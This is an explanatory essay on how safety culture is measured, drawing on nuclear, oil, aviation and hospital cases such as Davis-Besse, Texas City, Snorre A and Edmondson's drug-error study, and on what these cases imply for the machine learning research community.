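# Measuring safety culture in the machine learning research community

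## What safety culture is, and what a measure of it must do

Safety culture is the shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how a group treats risk in practice. It matters most when caution has a downside, such as a late restart or a missed deadline. The term originated in nuclear power and later spread to oil companies, airlines and hospitals. People concerned about artificial intelligence now also apply it to machine learning, in which computer systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

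Nobody can observe a culture directly, so an observer has to count or score something visible, called an indicator, and let it stand for the rest. A poor indicator does harm by reassuring people. For example, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had good ratings before the discovery in 2002 of a deep corrosion hole in its reactor's lid.

### A term from Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used the phrase "safety culture" in its report on the accident that year, now known as INSAG-1, but left its meaning open. The definition that people still quote came five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4. It defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in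 organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get the "attention warranted by their significance". The agency's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, is nearly the same. Other industries have their own definitions. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide for the railways, lists several, including the plainest, "The way we do things around here".

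INSAG wrote that attitudes are intangible but lead to "tangible manifestations", and that the task is to use these visible signs to test the attitudes underneath. It added that good procedures are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. This makes measurement harder, because the existence of a procedure is usually the easiest thing to see. The panel also predicted that organisations would respond to its description of a good safety culture by saying, "But this is what we do already".

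So it attached nine pages of questions, meant for self-examination rather than as a yes/no checklist. An outsider could learn much more from some of the answers than from others. One question is whether the company has issued a safety policy statement, which any company could do within a week. Others are whether anyone can name a case in which a person's attitude to safety decided a promotion, how often production interrupts scheduled training, and whether staff stick to the procedure when a quicker method is available. A company can answer these well only if someone there has given something up for safety.

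Beyond power plants, the panel also expected research organisations to watch for misuse or misinterpretation of their work. It asked whether researchers had a way to report findings that might overturn an earlier safety analysis, where they could appeal if the first report got no response, and how often they used these channels. How often researchers use a channel is better evidence than whether it exists, because an unused channel looks the same on paper as a busy one. Putting all this into practice went slowly. In a foreword seven years later, the IAEA (1998) conceded that the definition was widely known but that nobody had adequately summarised its practical applications.

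### Climate, culture and Schein's three levels

Dov Zohar measured something close to safety culture well before INSAG defined it. In 1980 Zohar published a 40-item questionnaire on how much safe conduct seemed to matter at work, tested in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Employees of the same company tended to agree with one another, and companies with higher scores tended to have safety programmes that safety inspectors judged more effective. Workers' beliefs about management's attitude to safety were one of the two most important factors.

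Zohar called this climate. Safety climate is what members of a group say, at one moment, about how much safety counts there, while culture underlies climate and changes more slowly. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, describe a climate survey as a snapshot that gives some indication of the culture. They note that researchers often confuse the two, and that many studies of "safety culture" in fact use climate questionnaires. Those questionnaires include more than fifty different variables among them. Griffin and Curcuruto cite a 2006 analysis that pooled 22 studies, in which questionnaires limited to workers' perceptions of their workplace tended to predict accidents better than ones that also included personal attitudes and beliefs. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, on a widely used survey of hospital staff, says that surveys can capture perceptions but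 generally not behaviour, values or competence.

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, developed a model of what lies beneath the snapshot. Schein's *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) separates three levels of culture. Artifacts are the surface level and cover everything a newcomer can see or hear, including buildings, ceremonies, organisation charts and the way people behave. Stated beliefs and values are the next level down, and are the reasons members give for what they do. Basic assumptions are the deepest level, and members take them so much for granted that acting otherwise seems inconceivable. Schein's example from engineering is the assumption that nobody would deliberately design something unsafe.

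Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptians used theirs as tombs, while the Maya used theirs as both tombs and temples. Stated values may be only aspirations or excuses. Hewlett-Packard praised teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

In Schein's model, a published list of values is an artifact, so a company's safety policy is a visible object that may or may not reflect what anyone there believes. Observed behaviour is also an artifact, and watching what people do does not by itself reveal why they do it. This matters less for safety than it might elsewhere, because people are injured or protected by conduct. An indicator that tracks conduct closely is therefore useful even if the assumptions behind the conduct remain unclear.

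To uncover those assumptions, Schein advises looking for places where practice contradicts the stated values and then finding out what drives the practice (quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*). Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, describes how a consultant does this by asking groups of workers to name the important rules of the job, then whether it is ever acceptable to break one, and finally why it is acceptable in that case. Utility workers in New York took off their safety glasses in manholes on hot days because the lenses steamed up and they could not see. Doctors kept failing to wash their hands despite rules and campaigns. When someone sincerely asked them why, they said it was inconvenient and took too long, and hospitals put in dispensers that were easier to reach. A questionnaire on the value of clean hands would probably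 have missed the problem, because the doctors would all have said that clean hands matter.

### The vocabulary of measurement

A lagging indicator records harm that has already happened, while a leading indicator is meant to change before harm happens. For teeth, the number of new cavities is a lagging indicator and the number of evenings without brushing is a leading one. INSAG-4 didn't use these terms, but it recommended tracking both the number and severity of significant events at a plant, which are lagging indicators, and the plant's backlog of pending work orders, which is a leading one.

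Reliability is how closely independent measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well an indicator measures what it is supposed to measure. If two visitors estimate how much someone reads by counting the books on their shelves, they will get the same number, so the count is reliable. But it may not be valid, because the owner may not have read the books. Zohar's study offered evidence of both. Employees' agreement with one another bears on reliability, and the match between their answers and the inspectors' judgements bears on validity. The evidence of validity is only as good as the judgement of the inspectors, who assessed safety programmes and did not count injuries.

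Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop being informative once people are rewarded for its value. For example, a call centre manager can partly judge how quickly staff solve problems from the average call length. If the manager starts paying a bonus for short calls, some staff will hang up on difficult customers, and the average will fall while the service gets worse.

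### Four questions for any indicator

Two people measuring the same group should get similar results. They usually do with simple counts, but often don't with scores that call for judgement, such as how open a manager is to criticism. When they disagree, the score may depend more on who did the scoring than on the group.

A measure of safety culture is valid, in the sense that matters here, if it tracks how people behave. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* argues for a strict standard in industry, that a factor in a climate survey should be called key only if it predicts actual safety performance. Machine learning has no injury rate to check against, so the measure has to be compared with what researchers do when caution is inconvenient, such as whether they run an extra test or hold back a release.

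How much damage Goodhart's law does to a measure depends largely on how hard it is to score well without changing conduct. A company can write a safety policy in a few days. If it refuses to promote a star candidate because of a careless attitude, it loses the star, and a company that does this regularly for show is hard to tell apart from one that means it.

A rise in a measure of safety culture should have only one interpretation. INSAG's measure of work-order backlog doesn't meet this requirement. A longer backlog may mean that a plant is neglecting repairs. It may also mean that staff have started to log small faults they used to ignore, which a manager should want. The length of the backlog alone doesn't show which is true, and a manager who punishes a rise will teach staff to stop logging faults.

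These tests conflict somewhat, because things that are easy to count consistently are often documents or statements, which tend to take little effort to produce. An indicator that fails one test can still be useful if people know which one it fails.

### Why machine learning is a hard case

A nuclear plant has an operator formally responsible for safety, a manager accountable for the site, and a regulator, but machine learning as a field has no equivalent. Its researchers work in universities and companies and meet at a handful of large conferences, where other researchers review their papers. No single employer could order a safety survey of them all, and no single regulator oversees them. Coordination happens by invitation, as when Partnership on AI, a voluntary body, and two partner institutes brought conference organisers and ethics researchers together in 2022. *Safety Critical AI* reports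 that the meeting considered how existing ethics review practices were working.

AI companies also keep much of their research in house, so anything an outsider counts in published papers covers only what the companies chose to show. The public research is scattered too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety. To collect the literature, they had to add papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because the newest work often appears as blog posts or preprints (papers posted before any review).

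The machine learning research community may not have a single culture. Schein describes culture as belonging to a group with a shared history, and he finds at least three subcultures even within a single company: executives who watch the finances, engineers who want to design out human error, and operators who deal with surprises. But he also holds that people in the same occupation share assumptions across organisations. Machine learning researchers plausibly share some because they trained in similar departments and submit to the same conferences. A single score for the whole field would still average over people in very different positions.

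Machine learning researchers do not seem to share the engineer's assumption that things should be safe. Kolt (2024) observes that nobody asks civil engineers for "safe bridges", because safety is part of building a bridge, whereas the AI industry puts far more effort into making systems capable than into making them safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes machine learning and safety-critical engineering as separate communities with different norms, and recommends joint conferences and courses in safety engineering to narrow the "culture gap". Missing feedback may partly explain the difference. David Manheim (2023), in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, argues that people pay more attention to risks they meet constantly or suffer from themselves, while most risks from AI are rare, lie in the future or fall on somebody else. The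 checklists and drills that sustain good habits in other industries deal with present dangers, and Manheim thinks most AI risks are not suited to that approach.

### Box-ticking, and culture as something to install

Manheim's main argument is that audits and standards help organisations where people care about safety, but most safety measures turn into box-ticking where people do not. For example, fraudulent companies have passed audits, and car makers have cheated on emissions tests. If this is right, audit results are hardest to trust in the organisations that most need auditing, and interpreting a measure of a culture requires some prior knowledge of that culture. Manheim does not dismiss audits of AI companies, since they could at least make a lack of safety common knowledge.

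According to *Auditing of AI* (2024), safety audits exist mainly to assess and improve an organisation's safety culture, but they can become a routine that wastes resources and gives a false sense of security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes that auditors of AI companies go beyond checking that policies exist and judge whether staff actively search for hidden faults before these cause an incident. Staff behaviour is a better thing to measure, but it is harder to score consistently.

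Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn engineers not to treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. Culture grows out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power. It affects which safety actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but does not put those actions into effect. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a senior one, but whether the overruling holds depends on whether the airline had already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

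Their best illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. A few engineers dissented, repeatedly warning against launching in cold weather, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from determining the decision. Kroll and colleagues similarly point out that an organisation can appoint an official critic but give that person no independence, information or influence, which creates only the appearance of scrutiny.

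Much of their evidence comes from examining disasters afterwards, so it doesn't show how many organisations had the same faults and no accident. Within that limit, the objection still seems right. It counts against trying to make work safer by raising indicator scores, but it doesn't rule out using indicators as evidence. It also suggests that a record of staff objections that changed a decision is worth more than a record that staff are allowed to object.

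### Whose safety?

All of this assumes that people agree on what safety means, and in AI they don't. In a nuclear plant, the accident people fear is a release of radiation. In AI, one group of researchers worries mainly about catastrophe from very capable future systems, and another about harms that current systems cause, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Kroll and colleagues belong to the second group and reject talk of existential risk from hypothetical inventions as a distraction.

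AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom address each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. A technical paper may have no particular reason to discuss the divide, so the figure does not measure hostility. The language model may have scored some papers wrongly, but the result is so lopsided that moderate errors would not change the overall finding.

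The disagreement affects which papers count as safety papers, and it can reverse the direction of an indicator. Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. At such a company, spending on AI safety research would have risen in the same year that the number of staff working on present harms fell.

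## Accidents that followed good scores in nuclear power and oil

Machine learning has few investigated accidents that could show whether an indicator of safety culture works. Nuclear power and oil have many, and a few sites had safety scores from before things went wrong. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had good ratings from its regulator, BP's refinery in Texas City had a low injury rate, and the Snorre A oil platform in the North Sea had good results on a staff survey.

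People remember these cases because a good score came before a bad outcome, so the cases don't show how often that happens. They are useful because investigators examined each site closely enough to find what the indicator had left out.

### Davis-Besse's green record

In April 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced a new way of rating reactors. It combines inspectors' findings with performance indicators that the plant's owner reports, such as failures of important systems, unplanned changes in power and leaks of reactor coolant. Each result gets a colour, from green (acceptable) through white and yellow to red. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that Davis-Besse received only green ratings until March 2002.

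That month the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the pressurised water at that spot, and it had begun to bulge. The NRC later estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed. According to *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016), on a single day in April 2002 the agency both announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's top-performing plants and reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

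One of the plant's measurements had changed. The NRC allows up to one gallon a minute of coolant leakage from unidentified sources. Until mid-1998, Davis-Besse leaked about 0.06 gallons a minute. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve, and settled between 0.15 and 0.25 after FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999. That was still far below the limit but roughly three times the old level. A fixed limit is a reasonable way to catch a large leak but a poor way to catch a slow change, because every value below the limit counts the same.

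Other signs were not part of any indicator. Before 1998 the air coolers in the reactor building seldom needed cleaning, but between late 1998 and May 2001 workers cleaned boric acid out of them 28 times. Filters in the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times, partly with rust. FirstEnergy made the cleaning a routine maintenance job. How people treat a strange fault that keeps coming back is probably about as direct a sign of safety culture as an outsider can get. The evidence was in the maintenance records, but nobody was reading them to judge safety culture.

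The rating system also made the problem harder to see. Under the new rules, inspection reports could discuss only issues of more than minor significance, so the leak, which was within the limit, no longer appeared in them. Plants that the NRC regarded as good performers received fewer inspections and less attention at regional meetings, which made it less likely that anyone would find problems that would lower their ratings.

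The plant's paperwork was also misleading. FirstEnergy planned to clean the reactor lid during the refuelling shutdown of 2000. It did not finish the job, but its work orders and later reports indicated that it had. A count of completed work orders would therefore have included the unfinished cleaning.

After the discovery, the NRC found many signs that FirstEnergy had put production ahead of safety. The company had restarted the reactor after shutdowns even though valves leaked. The restart schedule had determined how much acid workers could remove from the lid. For over a decade, the company had put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. All of these decisions came before the accident, and in each case caution would have taken time or money. According to GAO, they didn't count against the plant because neither the inspections nor the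 indicators assessed safety culture directly.

Some hindsight is involved here. A plant produces several hundred problem reports a month, and inspectors can follow up only a few of them.

### What the regulator changed

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) ranks Davis-Besse and the Millstone plant in Connecticut as the worst cases of poor safety culture. It reports that the NRC had already become more interested in safety culture before Davis-Besse, after many unresolved problems were discovered at Millstone in the mid-1990s. Millstone's licence required 150 hours of cooling after a shutdown before workers moved used fuel out of one reactor, but they frequently started early. A count of early starts would have been a good indicator of safety culture, because each one saved the plant time by breaking a safety rule.

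At Davis-Besse, the NRC made safety culture a condition of restarting. It asked FirstEnergy to assess its own culture, then carried out a special inspection of, among other things, the tools the company was using to monitor it (NRC, 2004). Doubts about whether the improvements would last helped delay the restart until March 2004. Even then, the agency required an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture every year for five years.

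GAO also recommended that the NRC develop a method for spotting early signs of deteriorating safety at all plants, including changes in an operator's approach to safety. The NRC refused, saying that getting involved in those aspects of a company's operations would amount to managing the company. Any regulator of culture faces this difficulty, because much of the best evidence is in ordinary management decisions about schedules, budgets and promotions.

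The NRC partly revised its approach. Its fact sheet on the incident lists changes to its review of plants' safety culture, meant to detect sooner when an operator has stopped treating safety as the highest priority. Since 2006, inspectors who find a fault have also recorded whether a weakness such as poor decision-making contributed to it. If a pattern recurs, the NRC can ask for a culture assessment. In 2011, the agency issued a policy statement listing the traits it expects in a healthy safety culture, but did not make them binding rules.

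This arrangement starts from things that went wrong, which are harder to fake than a statement of values. But it depends on an inspector noticing a fault and considering it important. At Davis-Besse, inspectors saw rust and boric acid and thought neither mattered much.

### Texas City and the injury rate

Oil refineries distinguish between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls, vehicle accidents and similar injuries to individual workers. Process safety means keeping flammable and toxic material inside the equipment. The two kinds of accident have largely different causes. Wearing gloves and holding the handrail makes a worker less likely to get hurt, but it does not make a tank less likely to overflow.

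On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a processing unit when a drum overfilled with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a stack, and explosions and fires followed (US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board [CSB], 2025). They killed 15 people and injured 180 (CSB, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007). Contract workers had just returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent personal injury record (Insurance Journal, 2012).

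The same article describes a similar event five years later on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Company executives had flown out partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that caused anyone to miss a day of work, and the rig exploded during their visit.

The injury figures that BP's board and managers saw were accurate. The panel that later investigated the company accepted that personal safety had improved significantly. But it criticized BP for taking falling injury rates as evidence that process safety was acceptable too, the trade journalist Uchenna Izundu reported. The injury rate was a reliable indicator and a valid measure of personal safety, but it had little to do with the risk of an explosion.

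The company's reliance on its injury rate is understandable. Minor injuries happen often enough for a monthly figure to rise and fall, so managers can set targets and reward improvement. A badly run refinery may go for decades without an explosion, so people tend to manage the injury figure instead.

The regulator also made the mistake of relying on injury rates. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the federal workplace safety agency concentrated its inspections on sites where these rates were high. It carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents over twenty years. So the injury rate gave BP no warning and also led inspectors to focus on other sites, much as the green ratings had done in Ohio.

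AI companies could make this mistake fairly easily. Offensive or mistaken chatbot replies are common enough to count every week, and a company could cut their number sharply without learning anything about how it handles rarer, more serious failures.

### The Baker Panel's survey

On the CSB's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel to examine safety culture at its five US refineries. It became known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker. The panel combined a staff survey with interviews, refinery visits and a document review (Rodriguez, 2011, *Impact of BP Baker Report*). Its mandate was specifically process safety, which the injury rate did not cover.

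The answers from people who worked at the refineries differed from site to site. The panel concluded that Cherry Point, in Washington State, had a very open and trusting environment, while BP had not established one at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. All five BP refineries were subject to the same corporate policies, so a score based on those policies would have been identical for all of them.

This is some evidence in favour of surveys, but it doesn't show that a survey would have predicted the explosion. The panel did its work afterwards, when workers at Texas City had seen colleagues die and everyone knew which site had failed. The workers might have given more positive answers in 2004.

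The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned in its published statement that time without an accident doesn't necessarily mean all is well. It can feed complacency, as workers come to rely on how things were done before. The panel wrote, "People can forget to be afraid." A lagging indicator of rare disasters therefore has a serious flaw, because a long run of zeros may weaken the caution that produced it.

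The two bodies that investigated BP differed on the role of cost-cutting. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reports that the panel found no evidence of BP intentionally skimping on safety to save money, whereas the CSB blamed "drastic cost-cutting" at the refinery. Whether a company knowingly trades safety for money is close to the core of safety culture. Two expert bodies with access to the same company disagreed on this, so an investigation after an accident is an imperfect standard, though better than most.

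### Snorre A and the survey of 2003

The Snorre A case is a more direct test than Davis-Besse's ratings or Texas City's injury rate, neither of which was designed to measure culture. Workers on the Snorre A platform completed a safety culture survey in 2003, and the platform nearly blew up in November 2004.

Lindberg describes the accident in detail in *Blowout on Snorre A*. The operator, Statoil, wanted to reuse part of a damaged well. As the crew pulled out tubing, the movement sucked gas up from the reservoir, and the gas escaped through the seabed directly beneath the platform. The gas concentration reached 60% of the level at which a spark could have ignited it, and the sea around the platform's legs appeared to boil. Helicopters evacuated most of the 216 people on board. The 35 who stayed mixed heavy mud and pumped it down the well, and they regained control the next morning with the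 mud tanks nearly empty.

Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority called the Snorre A blowout one of the most serious incidents ever on the country's continental shelf and thought luck had helped to prevent a disaster. Its investigators found 28 breaches of the regulations. They described failures to follow the company's own governing documents, poor understanding of risk assessments, and too little involvement by managers. A study by the company, Statoil (now Equinor), also found weaknesses in organisation, management and work processes, as summarised in Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005).

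Stian Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared the 2003 survey with the two investigations of the incident and found that the survey could not have predicted their findings. He had reported the comparison in a 2009 article, asking in its title whether assessing safety culture was a "mission impossible". According to Fleming and Cairns (2024), in *Safety Culture Indicators*, the workers' answers indicated a generally positive safety culture, but the investigations uncovered several problems with it.

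One possible reason is that the survey covered the wrong people. Of the 28 breaches, 21 occurred onshore while Statoil was planning the work, and only seven on the platform. A survey of the platform's workers may have described their own group fairly accurately and still missed the planners onshore. The investigators praised the workers' conduct during the blowout, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, since seven breaches did happen on the platform. The chief safety delegate also told a newspaper that successive owners had driven the platform too hard and maintained it too little, a complaint one would hope a survey would pick up.

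Statoil had taken over the platform only in 2003, and the survey may have preceded the blowout by more than a year, depending on the month it was done. But the earliest breach also dated from more than a year before the accident, so at least some of the trouble had probably begun by the time of the survey or began soon after.

Investigators may always find a bad culture after an accident because they are looking for one. They found 28 breaches on Snorre A, but nobody knows how many the same team would have found on a platform where nothing had happened. Still, the problems they identified seem to have been lasting. After a later incident at Statoil's Troll field, the regulator found largely the same kinds of breach, even though the company had worked extensively on them in the meantime (Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, *Statoil Troll Songa Endurance investigation of well control incident*).

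### The same test on a helicopter squadron

In *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) repeat Antonsen's comparison with a better survey and a much shorter gap between survey and accident. In 2013 they surveyed a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force. A few weeks later one of its helicopters struck a light post with its rotor while taxiing.

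For each of 28 topics, the survey asked members of the squadron to choose among five descriptions of a workplace, instead of using the usual scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The descriptions corresponded to five levels of maturity but appeared in random order. The researchers worded them as neutrally as they could, so that people could not easily pick out the "right" answer. They then matched the findings of the official accident investigation, in which they had played no part, to the same levels.

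| Topic | Most common survey answer | What the accident investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| Following rules | Crews can recognise when a rule should be questioned, and handle the risk (63%) | The crew departed from standard radio calls and turned left without clearance from the loadmaster |
| Openness | People share their mistakes as a matter of course (50%) | The co-pilot saw the light post, judged it far enough away and did not mention it |
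| Authority | Every employee can judge safety and act on that judgement (87%) | The crew rejected a parking spot they thought too small and chose another |

The survey and the investigation agree quite well on authority, but the use of that authority led to the accident. On most other topics, the investigators described a less mature culture than the squadron had described. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the assessment predicted little, and that what it did predict was the opposite of what happened.

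The second half of that conclusion is too strong. There was one accident, and only 31 of the squadron's 76 members had replied. Showing that high scores predict accidents would require data from many squadrons, with more accidents among those that scored well. The researchers also decided themselves which level each finding belonged to, and some of the matches look doubtful. For instance, they counted the expectation that employees know the rules as evidence about rule-breaking.

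The weaker conclusion is better supported. Even with a different question format and a gap of only a few weeks, the squadron's description of itself did not match what the crew did. People may sincerely believe they would speak up about a hazard, then see a light post on a routine afternoon and say nothing because it looks far enough away.

### Studies that do find a link

Surveys have done better in larger studies. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) used 2,876 responses from 63 nuclear power sites, which were nearly all the sites in the United States. They compared each site's average answers with measures of plant performance, including unplanned reactor shutdowns and the regulator's findings. Sites with better survey scores tended to perform better in the same year. The relationship with performance a year later was weaker and less consistent.

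A correlation runs from 0, for no relationship, to 1 or −1, for a perfect one. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, by the usual standard. The study also compared several parts of the survey with several performance measures, so we should expect a few correlations to reach that size by luck. Still, the overall pattern would be hard to explain if the survey answers were just noise.

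Outside nuclear power, the evidence comes mostly from injuries. Christian and colleagues (2009) pooled 90 studies and estimated a correlation of −0.39 between a work group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, after a correction for measurement error. For the perceptions of single workers the figure was only −0.14. The difference makes sense if one person's answers mix the state of the workplace with that person's mood and luck, and averaging over a group removes some of the mixture. (How much a group's members have to agree before an average means anything is a separate calculation.)

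The main worry about these figures is that an injury may lower the climate score if workers fill in the questionnaire after a colleague has been hurt. A later meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues (2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate score better than the score predicted later injuries. The score also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, but it still had some predictive value. Zohar, whose 1980 questionnaire started this line of research, measured climate in 53 work groups at one factory in a study published in 2000 and found that it predicted minor injuries over the following five months.

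Most of these studies test climate surveys against ordinary workplace injuries, but BP had a low rate of such injuries before the Texas City explosion. A questionnaire could predict cut hands very well and still be useless for predicting explosions. Morrow and colleagues used measures of plant performance instead, but some of those came from the same regulator whose ratings had stayed green at Davis-Besse. Researchers mostly compare surveys with indicators that have themselves failed before a major accident or near miss.

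The true relationship between survey scores and safety outcomes could also be stronger than the measured one. US nuclear sites all operate under one regulator and share many practices, and the effect of culture is harder to detect when sites differ little. Shutdowns and injuries also depend partly on luck, which weakens any correlation with them.

### What a correlation can predict for one site

Suppose that survey scores and safety records both follow a bell curve across many sites. Real injury counts don't, since most small sites have none in a given year, but the assumption gives a rough idea of what the numbers mean. The rows for 0.14 and 0.39 use the two estimates from Christian and colleagues, without the minus sign, and 0.30 is an illustrative value between them.

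| Size of correlation | Share of the variation in safety records that scores account for | Chance that the higher-scoring of two sites has the better record | Share of the top quarter by score that falls in the worst quarter by record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.14 | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% | 14% |
| 0.39 | 15% | 63% | 11% |

At a correlation of 0.30, a company that owned hundreds of sites would do noticeably better by sending its inspectors to the low scorers than by choosing at random. The score is much less helpful for judging a single site. About one in seven of the best scorers would still have a record among the worst, and the better-scoring of two sites would have the better record only three times in five.

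Major accidents make this harder because they are so rare. Suppose a refinery with a good culture has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an explosion each year, and one with a poor culture has a 1 in 500 chance. Despite this large difference in risk, both will almost certainly go ten years without an explosion, since their chances of having one are only about 0.5% and 2%. An observer can therefore learn very little from a quiet decade about which refinery has the good culture. If the well-run refinery explodes, that doesn't prove that the measure was worthless.

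So the accidents do not really contradict the correlations. Surveys probably contain some information about safety, but a site that scores well can still be dangerous. The NRC roughly treated its green ratings as a reason to stop looking for problems, and the accidents show that a good score does not justify this.

This kind of study would be difficult to repeat on AI companies. Morrow and colleagues had 63 sites doing similar work and reporting comparable results. With ten companies, a correlation would have to be about 0.63 in size to be distinguishable from chance, which is well above anything in this literature. There is also no agreed record of AI companies' safety performance to correlate the scores with.

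### Indicators for improvement

Fleming and Cairns argue in the subtitle of their paper that indicators are for improvement rather than assessment. To find measures that railways could use, they collected 154 indicators of safety culture from regulators, industry bodies and earlier research in several high-hazard industries. Experts removed 35 that were not clearly related to safety culture or that they could not agree on. Six other experts then rated the remaining 119 for clarity, relevance and practicality. Fewer than 30 passed, and only four of those were numerical.

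Numerical measures did badly for much the same reason as INSAG's backlog of work orders. A count of near-miss reports can rise because there is more danger, because staff are more honest, or because a manager has set a monthly quota. The surviving items are mostly judgements, such as whether employees take part in investigating incidents, or whether the organisation acts on hazards promptly even when it is costly. The question about acting on hazards would have been a very good one to ask at Davis-Besse. Other items rely more on what people say, such as whether staff report feeling empowered to stop work, and the Dutch squadron would presumably have scored well on that one.

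The experts' ratings show only which indicators look sensible to people who know the field. Fleming and Cairns acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would score the surviving indicators consistently, or whether the scores track safety culture. Two rounds of review are better than none, and apparently more than most indicators get, but they would not have caught the problem with the Snorre A survey, which presumably also looked sensible.

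They compare an indicator to a health tracker and a full culture assessment to a medical examination. A full assessment combines documents, interviews, observation and a survey, which is so much work that organisations tend to do one only every three to five years. Organisations can use indicators between assessments. A railway that wants workers to take more part in investigations could record how often they do so now, change its practice, and check again at set intervals. The change in that figure can show whether the effort is working, even if the starting figure is a poor guide to the railway's culture as a whole.

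Improvement and assessment overlap more than the subtitle suggests, since checking progress is also a kind of assessment. Goodhart's law is the stronger reason to distinguish them, and Fleming and Cairns expect it to apply once a culture metric becomes a target. A manager who uses the metric privately to find weak spots gains nothing by inflating it.

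## Hospital error reports, where a higher count can be good news

When a hospital ward files more error reports, its staff may be making more errors or admitting to more of them. Counts of near misses in other industries have the same problem, but it is easier to study in hospitals, because patients' records give researchers a second way to look for errors.

### The wards that seemed to make more mistakes

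In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) set out to test whether well-run hospital teams make fewer drug errors. This seemed likely because doctors, pharmacists and nurses all handle a drug before it reaches the patient, and a good team should coordinate better.

The study covered eight units chosen at random from two city teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have. Of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 159 returned a survey about their unit and its nurse manager. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, then observed each unit, interviewed its staff and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes.

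The error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Contrary to Edmondson's expectation, units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlations for the quality of relationships and the unit's perceived performance were almost the same. The result became slightly stronger after an adjustment for severity of illness, so sicker patients did not explain it.

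Edmondson argues that the number of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. The second researcher's ranking supports this, since the more open units tended to have higher error rates, with one clear exception. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse there said of a mistake, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

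The way investigators found each error also suggests that well-led units reported more errors rather than made more. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that chart review also found, the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance. If the well-led units had made more errors, the link should have been as clear in the charts as in the staff's own reports. Drug harm that involved no error was not linked to how well a unit was run, so the good units probably weren't just keeping fuller records of everything.

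With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. The survey's most direct measures of willingness to report also had weaker correlations with the error rate, 0.55 and 0.44, and neither was statistically significant. Edmondson accepts that the study could not separate actual errors from detected ones and does not show that open units make fewer errors. The study does give a good reason not to rank wards by their error counts.

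### Reporting rates in English hospitals

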